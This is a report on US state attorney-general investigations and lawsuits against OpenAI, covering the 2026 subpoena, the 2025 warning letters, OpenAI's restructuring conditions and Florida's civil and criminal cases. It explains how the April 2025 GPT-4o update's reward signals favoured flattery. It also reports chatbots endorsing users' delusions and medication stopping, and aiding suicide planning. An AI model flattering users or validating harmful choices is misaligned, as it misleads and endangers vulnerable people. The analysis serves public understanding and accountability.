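| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed people to real-world help was therefore true most of the time in the summer of 2026, at least for teenagers, but about a quarter of responses offered no professional resource. ChatGPT did better on suicide and self-harm, naming a hotline in 88% of responses before the launch and 77% afterwards. The launch may not have caused the declines, since OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The group's clinical reviewers also considered much of the advice sound.

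OpenAI's ban on advertising to children dates from about the time it began testing advertisements in the US, on 9 February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised not to show advertisements in accounts where users say they are under 18 or where it predicts that they are. It also promised to keep them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Because the ban relies on age prediction, a 13-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult can still see advertisements.

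Another gap concerns people who use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, which the company has updated since the trial began, says that advertisements in logged-out use are "appropriate for all audiences". Children can presumably see those too. OpenAI could answer that it claimed only to have banned advertising that "targets" children.

Common Sense Media objects that the promise appears in OpenAI's help articles but not in its legal documents. The omission matters less to an attorney general than to a customer suing for breach of contract, because a false statement on a help page can still be deceptive under New York's section 349.

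### What the safeguards leave out

The safeguards mainly address two of the subpoena's nine subjects, minors and advertising. They do little for seniors. An older person can name a trusted contact, but the feature covers only self-harm, so the contact would not be alerted to a scam or dangerous medical advice.

OpenAI's advertising rules touch on consumer and health data. The company says advertisers never see users' conversations, but it uses those conversations itself to choose advertisements. It matches advertisements to the subject of the current chat and, if personalisation is on, to past chats and saved memories. The rules also keep advertisements away from health topics, but that restriction does not determine how long OpenAI stores what people write about their health or whether it trains models on it.

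None of the measures in the June statement deals directly with sycophancy. On engagement, OpenAI had said in May that ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised teenagers break reminders, but Common Sense Media's testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts. OpenAI's advertising help page tells users, "We don't optimize for time spent." New York could check that claim against the engagement records it requested.

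### What a pledge to cooperate means

OpenAI's pledge to cooperate commits it to little beyond what the law already required, since the subpoena is compulsory. A company can say it is cooperating whether it hands over documents promptly or has its lawyers negotiate for months over each request.

A cooperating company can still object that a request is too broad, deny that it broke any law, and withhold privileged documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice. If an OpenAI lawyer wrote a memo on whether the company could advertise ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, the memo would probably be privileged. Safety tests would not become privileged just because the memo discussed them.

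OpenAI has a strong reason to keep its privileged documents confidential. Dozens of people are suing OpenAI, and most US courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs.

The pledge would mean more if OpenAI did more than the subpoena requires. It could send engineers to explain how age prediction works, or agree to pause the states' deadline for suing. Companies sometimes do both, hoping for a better settlement, but the public rarely learns of it while an investigation is open.

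OpenAI has reasons to cooperate with the investigation. Challenging the subpoena in court could make its contents public while the company is trying to raise money and prepare a share offering. According to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, an injunction restricting the product itself is a larger risk than disclosure. OpenAI would have more influence over such terms in a settlement than after losing a case.

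OpenAI also needs good relations with some of these officials, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the nonprofit that controls the company. In April 2026, OpenAI asked both to investigate its rival Elon Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). After that request, it would be awkward for OpenAI to resist an investigation by attorneys general.

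OpenAI's promise to cooperate is weak evidence of what it will do, because almost any company in this position would have promised the same, including one that planned to resist.

### OpenAI's positions on state regulation

In March 2025, fifteen months before the subpoena, OpenAI sent the White House a proposal for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The partnership, proposed by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, would spare the companies "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). State legislatures had 741 AI bills pending at the time.

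Lehane described the proposal in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025). Companies would voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, review their models. In return, they could receive protection from liability, including preemption (federal law overriding state law). Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations* quotes Lehane as saying that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI conceded in its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress", according to the National Law Review.

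Congress did not pass such a law, and by May 2026 OpenAI was lobbying the states instead. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes a plan that Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI encourages a "critical mass" of states to pass AI safety laws that the industry can accept, hoping these laws will become the basis of national policy. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois proposal that would go further than the laws in California and New York by requiring outside audits of AI developers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said he was pleasantly surprised by the endorsement.

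OpenAI kept to this approach after the subpoena. On 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the California, New York and Illinois legislation as a step towards a common national baseline. The company seems to have wanted one set of national rules in both years, but in 2026 it was willing to build them from state laws and to accept audits that would take time and money.

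That willingness is weak evidence of how OpenAI will treat the June investigation. The laws it supports mainly concern severe risks from the most capable models, and OpenAI could accept audits for those risks while denying that ChatGPT's flattery deceives anyone. OpenAI can also lobby over the wording of a new safety law before legislators pass it, whereas New York's consumer-protection statute, which the attorney general can apply to ChatGPT, is already in force.

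## The attorneys general's warning letters of 2025

Attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about their concerns in August, September and December 2025, well before New York served its subpoena. Two of the letters went to the whole industry and one to OpenAI alone. A warning letter cannot force a company to hand over documents or change a product, but it can matter in a later case, because the company will struggle to claim that nobody told it of the risk. Evidence of a warning is especially useful in Colorado, where the company's state of mind matters.

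### The August letter on children

On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the chief executives of 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. The signatories came from 42 states and two territories (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

The attorneys general sent the letter in response to internal documents showing that Meta had allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay" with children, including eight-year-olds. They wrote that they were "uniformly revolted" and that the conduct appeared to break their jurisdictions' criminal laws. Many of them had complained to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexualised content. The letter also cited two lawsuits, one against Google alleging that a chatbot had steered a teenager towards suicide, and another alleging that a Character.AI chatbot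 had hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents.

None of these allegations concerned OpenAI, although Adam Raine's parents sued the company the next day.

The letter's legal argument was thin. The attorneys general wrote that the companies benefit from children's engagement and so have a legal obligation to them "as consumers". They added that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is no more excusable when a machine does it. They named no statute, set no deadline and asked for no particular safeguard. The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged in its press release that the letter proposed no specific enforcement actions. The letter's strongest statement was its last line: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The word "knowingly" made that standard harder to meet than the one in New York's law.

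The officials also admitted some fault, writing that social media had harmed children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough".

Few companies replied publicly. Replika, which makes a companion chatbot, told 404 Media (*Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*) that it shared the officials' commitment and had designed its product only for adults. Meta declined to comment on the letter, but it had recently introduced controls meant to stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm, eating disorders and inappropriate romance with teenagers.

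### California, Delaware and OpenAI's restructuring

Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, wrote to OpenAI on 5 September, after meeting its lawyers in Wilmington that week. They cited the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both of which followed conversations with a chatbot. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They also told OpenAI that it and the rest of the industry "are not where they need to be" on safety (Miller, 2025, *OpenAI approval for transition to for-profit hinges on safety, US states warn*).

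Charity law gave these two officials a power over OpenAI that the other 48 state attorneys general lacked. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders to object if its directors stray from its purpose, so Delaware law has the attorney general represent the people it is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most work, benefits everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, even one formed elsewhere, and OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

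OpenAI also needed both offices to let its restructuring proceed. In May 2025, after talks with them, it dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of its for-profit business. It then proposed to leave the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a public mission as well as its shareholders. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* recounts that Bonta and Jennings reminded the board that this plan "is subject to review". An attorney general who suspects a deceptive practice usually has to investigate and then sue, but Bonta and Jennings could object to a transaction that OpenAI wanted to complete.

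The pressure seems to have had some effect. Later that month, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Sam Altman and by what OpenAI had done since the Raine lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Both attorneys general agreed in late October not to oppose the restructuring, on conditions. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains these terms on safety:

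- On safety and security questions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions in this area. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can attend all of the company's board meetings.
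- OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks "to teens and others".

California also obtained quarterly meetings with senior managers, advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission.

Most of these terms determine who makes safety decisions at OpenAI. Only the clause on teenagers deals directly with what happens to users, and it is so vague that almost any measure would satisfy it. The memorandum also preserves each side's rights in other litigation, so it does not stop California from joining a consumer-protection case.

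The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a loss for the public. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not yet appointed a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, as the agreement required it to do within a year.

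### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

The December letter was mainly about sycophancy, or models' tendency to flatter and agree with users. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

Once a model has learned to produce text, OpenAI trains it further by giving it prompts, scoring its replies, and adjusting it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety, and popularity with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

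Changing the weights can change which reply wins. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can either answer candidly or flatter the user. The numbers here are invented.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs-up signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if thumbs count for 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Total if thumbs count for 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

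Given the same two replies, training favours the candid one at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight.

Human raters can introduce the same bias. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, whose work the attorneys general cited in December, tested the models that learn human preferences and score replies during training. Using 266 common misconceptions, they found that these models sometimes scored a well-written reply that agreed with the user above a correct one, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

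OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon reported that ChatGPT had praised absurd business ideas and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. When another user said they had stopped their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." A third said that after an hour ChatGPT was insisting they were a divine messenger. These are users' accounts, and some users may have been trying to provoke the model, but OpenAI did not dispute the general pattern.

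By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version, but that some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not test for it, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The trial had much the same weakness as the training, because people asked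 whether they like a flattering model tend to say yes.

### The December letter

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general wrote to the same 13 companies, this time addressing their legal representatives. The copy posted by the Iowa Attorney General (2025) has 42 signatories, from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) gives the same number of attorneys general for the June investigation.

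California signed the August letter but not the December one. Its agreement with OpenAI does not seem to explain the change, since Delaware had secured similar commitments and still signed in December. Forty-seven states signed at least one of the two letters. Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin signed neither, and Kansas sued OpenAI in October 2026.

The attorneys general described sycophancy largely in OpenAI's own words, taking the phrase "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" from the company's account of the April update. They paired sycophancy with "delusional outputs", which they defined as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including replies in which a chatbot poses as a human. This definition is broad enough to cover ordinary factual mistakes, which no AI company can yet prevent entirely.

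They linked such outputs to several deaths, including those of a 76-year-old man in New Jersey and a 14-year-old in Florida, and to poisonings, domestic violence and hospitalisations for psychosis. They also listed ten kinds of disturbing conversation with children. In one, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents.

The evidence was uneven across the companies. The New Jersey case involved a Meta chatbot, and the attorneys general cited one advocacy group's report on Character.AI for eight of the ten conversations. They sent identical demands to all 13 companies without showing that each company's product had the same faults.

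The letter names four kinds of civil law that the companies might be breaking:

- duties to warn users about risks;
- rules against marketing defective products;
- consumer-protection statutes;
- laws that protect children's privacy online.

The attorneys general also pointed out that many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit an offence or to coerce a person into suicide. They added that giving mental-health advice without a licence is illegal. They also cited two state laws on online services for children, a Maryland law that requires companies to assess the impact of their products and a Vermont law that imposes a duty of care.

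Some of the letters' legal arguments were weaker than they looked. Vermont's law was not due to take effect until January 2027, so no company could have been violating it in 2025. The attorneys general also argued that chatbots which urge children to keep secrets violate parental rights, but the Supreme Court cases they cited limit governments, not private companies.

The attorneys general demanded 16 safeguards. Before releasing a model, a company should test it for sycophantic and delusional outputs, commit to publishing the results, and let independent researchers evaluate the model and publish their findings without the company's approval. After release, it should log incidents publicly, respond to the most serious ones within a stated time, such as 24 hours, notify users who received a harmful reply, and recall a model it cannot fix. It should also keep a warning about harmful outputs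 permanently visible on the screen where people type.

The attorneys general also wanted the companies to keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue, name the executives responsible, and tie staff performance measures to safety as well as growth. For children, they wanted conversations suited to the user's age and a published rule on when a company will alert parents, mental-health professionals or the police.

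Many of these demands go further than the laws the letter cites. The attorneys general did not identify a statute that requires an AI company to recall a chatbot or submit to an outside audit. They asked each company to confirm within 38 days, by 16 January 2026, that it would adopt the changes.

The companies said little in public. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that OpenAI was reviewing the letter, said that it "shares their concerns", and was working on ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress. This response did not commit OpenAI to the 16 safeguards. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or any other company committed to them by the deadline, or what came of any meetings with the states.

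OpenAI had already promised a few of the changes. In May 2025, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would explain the known limitations of each update. Its April rollback was also close to the recall that the states wanted. But the May promises did not include audits that regulators could read, a permanent warning or notices to affected users.

### Whether sycophancy breaks consumer-protection law

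The attorneys general asserted that sycophancy may be unlawful but gave little explanation. They relied mainly on calling it a "dark pattern", a term for designs that push people into choices against their own interests, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Regulators already treat some dark patterns as unfair or deceptive, so the label would leave the states with much less to argue. But it fits awkwardly, because companies usually build dark patterns on purpose, while the same letter describes sycophancy as something developers did not intend.

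A better deception case would start with what OpenAI has told the public. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, instructs them not to be sycophantic and says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Anyone who relied on that would have expected candid answers. But in April 2025, despite its own testers' doubts, OpenAI released a model update that it had not tested for flattery. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

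An unfairness claim fits the facts even better, because the state would not need to find a misleading statement. OpenAI has acknowledged that sycophancy can raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, which would help a state show that injury was likely. Users could not easily have avoided the harm, because flattery works by seeming like honest praise, and a delusional person is poorly placed to notice it. The benefit to weigh against this harm is that people enjoyed the replies. New York probably could not bring this claim over the events of April 2025, because its power to bring unfairness claims is too recent.

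OpenAI's best answer is that it made a mistake and fixed it. It spotted the problem within two days of completing the release, restored the old version by the following Tuesday, and published an account of what had gone wrong. A product that falls short of its maker's stated aims may be defective without the maker necessarily having deceived anyone, and an instruction to a model is not obviously a promise to a customer. There is also no agreed line between a supportive reply and a sycophantic one, so a company could not tell in advance how much agreement the law allows. The update was in use for less than a week, far too short a time to explain most of the deaths and delusions the attorneys general listed. If states treat a company's candid account of a mistake as an admission of wrongdoing, other companies will publish less.

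That answer is probably good enough for the April episode alone. It is much weaker for anything that happened after 2 May 2025, when OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even if user trials looked good. A state would have little to complain about if OpenAI kept that commitment. But if OpenAI skipped the sycophancy tests, or released a model that failed them, the state could bring a fairly ordinary deception claim over a false assurance to the public, without having to persuade a judge that flattery itself is illegal.

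Only OpenAI's internal records can settle this. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

### How the December demands compare with the subpoena

An overlap counts as documented here if the subject appears in both the December letter and the Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, as quoted on Slashdot, and as inferred if the connection is only plausible.

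| Subject of the subpoena | Closest match in the December letter | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The main subject of the letter | Documented |
| Minors | Several safeguards for children | Documented |
| Engagement and retention | A complaint that chatbots manipulate users to increase retention | Documented |
| Seniors | The elderly, named among the people harmed | Documented, but no safeguard is specific to them |
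| Company policies | Demands for policies on sycophancy and dark patterns | Inferred, because New York may want other policies |
| Deep learning models | Demands for safety tests and details of training changes | Inferred |
| Consumer data | Children's online privacy | Inferred |
| Health data | Unlicensed mental-health advice, but nothing on data | Inferred, and weak |
| Advertising | A demand to keep revenue out of safety decisions | Inferred, and weak |

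The claim that the letter led to the subpoena is also an inference. New York and Colorado, the two states with the best evidence of a leading role in the investigation, both signed the letter, but so did most states. Two states picked at random would both be signatories more than half the time. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong said in his office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) that he expected his colleagues to "remain active and engaged on this in the coming year". He did not mention a subpoena, and no official has publicly said that the investigation was prompted by OpenAI's reply or the lack of one.

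The questions about sycophancy are the best evidence of a connection to the December letter, most of which was about that subject. Investigators would ask almost any large consumer app about advertising, children and personal data, but few would think to ask about sycophancy unless they had been following the problem. The subjects that only weakly match the letter suggest that the states' concerns had also widened since then. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, two months after the letter, which may be why New York asked about advertising when the December signatories had not.

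## Florida's lawsuit and criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, eleven days before New York served its subpoena. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) describes the case as the first state lawsuit against the company over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design. Uthmeier was already running a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shared responsibility for a mass shooting at Florida State University.

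### The ten claims

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities, from the nonprofit foundation at the top to the subsidiary that manages ChatGPT subscriptions. Four of its ten claims are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's consumer-protection statute. Most of the other six are based on common law, the rules made by judges in earlier decisions.

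| Claim | What Florida has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | The conduct offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favoured OpenAI |
| 3. Deceptive practices | OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| 4. Unfair use of children's data | OpenAI broke the federal children's privacy law, which makes the conduct unfair under Florida law |
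| 5. Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and harm followed |
| 6. Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded a serious danger |
| 7. Defective design | ChatGPT's design is unreasonably dangerous and caused harm |
| 8. Failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of known dangers, and harm followed |
| 9. Fraud | OpenAI knowingly made false claims about safety, and people relied on them |
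| 10. Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health or the community at large |

Every claim except fraud is also against Altman.

Some of these claims are much weaker than others. Unconscionability is mainly about one-sided contracts, but Florida's main complaint under that claim is that OpenAI misled people about safety, which is not a contract term. In the fraud claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but Florida courts normally require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false.

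The nuisance claim must overcome *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's attempt to hold gun makers responsible for shootings. Florida could distinguish that case because a gun maker loses control of a weapon after selling it, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time.

### What Florida alleges

Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that OpenAI does nothing effective to stop them. The state contrasts this with OpenAI's advertising claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It considers the parental controls inadequate because a child doesn't have to link an account to a parent's. Florida also claims that ChatGPT fosters addiction in teenagers and weakens their ability to think critically.

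The self-harm allegations come largely from lawsuits by bereaved families. According to the complaint, ChatGPT helped Adam Raine plan his suicide and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. The complaint also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then supplied detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

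Florida links ChatGPT to two sets of killings in the state, the Florida State University shooting and the 2026 deaths of two University of South Florida graduate students. It also lists several attacks elsewhere, including one in which a man killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was poisoning him.

Florida alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without their parents' knowledge. ChatGPT can be used without an account, so OpenAI starts collecting a child's information before any parent has seen its terms. By default, it also uses conversations to improve its models and stores personal details in ChatGPT's memory. Florida argues that this violates the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA applies to a general-audience service only when the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child. Florida infers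 that knowledge from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that knowing some users are children is different from knowing which ones.

Florida wants a jury trial, damages, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Wilful violations include those where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of, say, 20,000 users under 13, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. The state also wants permanent orders requiring OpenAI to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13 and barring it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. In its June complaint, Florida did not ask the court to halt the development of new models.

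### What is established so far

The complaint gives only Florida's side, and no court has yet tested it. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes all other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but cannot vouch for them first-hand. Most of the complaint's 128 footnotes cite news articles, academic studies, OpenAI's website and other people's lawsuits. None cites an internal document that Florida obtained from OpenAI. Even for the alleged gunman's chats, which the state's own prosecutors had reviewed, the complaint mostly cites a lawsuit by a victim's widow.

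There is no serious dispute that OpenAI published the advertisements and safety statements that Florida quotes, that it lets people use ChatGPT without an account, or that it has admitted an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering. Florida still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the deaths and injuries, that OpenAI designed it to be addictive, and that the company knew enough about the danger to be at fault.

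The evidence for several of these points is weaker than it seems. Florida connects OpenAI's admission about flattery to Adam Raine's death, but he died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the company finished releasing the update the admission concerned. Earlier versions may have had the same fault, though the admission does not prove it. The complaint also cites an experiment in which chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan 90% of the time when she proposed staying in her bedroom for a month, but that figure covers a group of chatbots and does not show how ChatGPT performed. Another study found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, which could also mean that lonely people use it more.

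Florida also claims that ChatGPT has no way to verify a user's age, but does not mention OpenAI's age-prediction system. Criticizing that system's reported error rate might have been a stronger argument.

### Altman's personal liability

Running OpenAI does not by itself make Altman liable. Under *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals-court decision, an individual can be liable under the state's consumer-protection act only for taking a direct part in the improper conduct. Florida therefore alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release. Its most specific example is the release of GPT-4o. When OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a competing model, it allegedly moved its own launch to the day before Google's and cut months of safety testing to one week. According to the complaint, Altman overruled staff who asked for more time.

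If Florida can prove this, it will connect a decision by Altman to the model that Raine and several others in the complaint used. But that decision came almost a year before Raine's death, and OpenAI changed the model in the meantime. Florida would also need to show that longer testing would have found the fault and that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

Much of the complaint's material on Altman has little to do with users in Florida. The complaint devotes 31 paragraphs to his career, including his first start-up, his departure from the investment firm Y Combinator, and the OpenAI board's decision to fire him in November 2023. Former colleagues accuse him of habitual lying. Courts generally do not accept evidence of someone's character as proof of what they did on a particular occasion, so a judge may exclude much of this material.

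Altman, who lives in California, can also argue that a Florida court has no power over him personally. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court held that an executive's out-of-state work for a company is generally not enough to give a Florida court that power. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Florida left Altman out of its fraud claim, so to use the exception it would have to rely on its other allegations of deliberate wrongdoing.

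### How a product-defect claim differs from a deception claim

A deception claim depends on whether what a company said was true. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it was not, the company could comply in future by no longer calling it safe or by adding a clear warning, without changing the chatbot. A design-defect claim concerns the chatbot itself, so OpenAI could be liable even if it had never advertised, and a warning might not be enough if a safer design was available.

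Defective design is a "strict liability" claim, so Florida would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Florida courts mainly ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The complaint argues that nobody expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. It also argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have built it without the harmful features, though it gives little detail about that safer design.

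Causation is much harder to prove for a defect than for deception. An advertisement can violate the consumer-protection act if it is likely to mislead, even if no one was hurt. For a defect claim, Florida must prove that the design caused an actual injury, often one that a user or a third person inflicted deliberately. The state probably included the defect claims anyway because the consumer-protection act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. Florida needs another legal basis to recover damages for the deaths it describes. OpenAI could still object that the right to those damages belongs to the families.

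There is also a dispute about whether ChatGPT is a product. Product-liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and ladders, and courts have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three private lawsuits over the university shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

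The most relevant ruling favours Florida in part. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of Character.AI in federal court in Florida over her son's suicide. The judge allowed product-liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. Under that approach, missing age checks would count as a possible defect, but the content of a particular answer might not. Sycophancy falls between the two because it results from how OpenAI trained the model, but users encounter it only as words. A Florida state court does not have to follow the ruling.

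### The criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. On 9 April 2026, Uthmeier announced that he was investigating ChatGPT's alleged role in the shooting. At first, his office would not say whether the investigation was civil or criminal (Caputo, 2026, *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting*). On 21 April, he announced that it was criminal.

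Uthmeier said an initial review of chat logs showed the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, asking ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the most people would be on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The civil complaint alleges that he also asked about the publicity such attacks attract. These are the state's descriptions of the logs, and the excerpts it chose may leave out important context, such as how far apart the questions were.

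The legal theory is that OpenAI could be a "principal" in the crime. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a person in committing a crime may be a principal, and a principal is as guilty as the person who carries it out (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Uthmeier said that "if that bot were a person", it would be charged as a principal in first-degree murder (Gold (2026), *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*).

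The main difficulty is that the bot is not a person. Florida's standard jury instructions require a principal to have consciously intended that the crime take place, and to have said or done something meant to help. A company usually commits a crime through its employees, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's conversations before the shooting or wanted him to succeed. Prosecutors could argue that ChatGPT acted as OpenAI's agent, but they would still have to show that someone had the required intent.

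*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows how unusual the evidence may have to be. A federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has conceded nothing similar, and a murder trial has a higher standard of proof than a civil case like *Rice*.

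Prosecutors might have a better chance with manslaughter by culpable negligence, a lesser charge that requires reckless disregard for human life but no intent to kill. The subpoenas seem relevant to this charge. Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution asked about OpenAI's policies on training its model to handle users' threats to harm themselves or others, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). If OpenAI was warned internally that ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks and decided to do nothing, that would be strong evidence of recklessness. Prosecutors would also have to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths, which is difficult if the same information was easy to find elsewhere.

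Florida prosecutors have brought charges like these against a company before. In 1999, they charged SabreTech, an aircraft-maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over a 1996 crash that killed 110 people. They dropped those charges in 2001, when the company pleaded no contest to a charge involving hazardous waste.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the university shooting and says the chatbot only provided factual information. In response to the June lawsuit, OpenAI described its safety work, acknowledged that this work "will not bring a child back", and said it was determined to get this right (Law360, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, 2026).

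In the private lawsuits over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. This is a good answer to some of Florida's allegations, since ChatGPT adds little danger by repeating, for example, event times that a university already lists on its website. The argument is much less convincing against the claims that ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal teenager or endorsed a man's delusions about his mother, because neither involved supplying a neutral fact.

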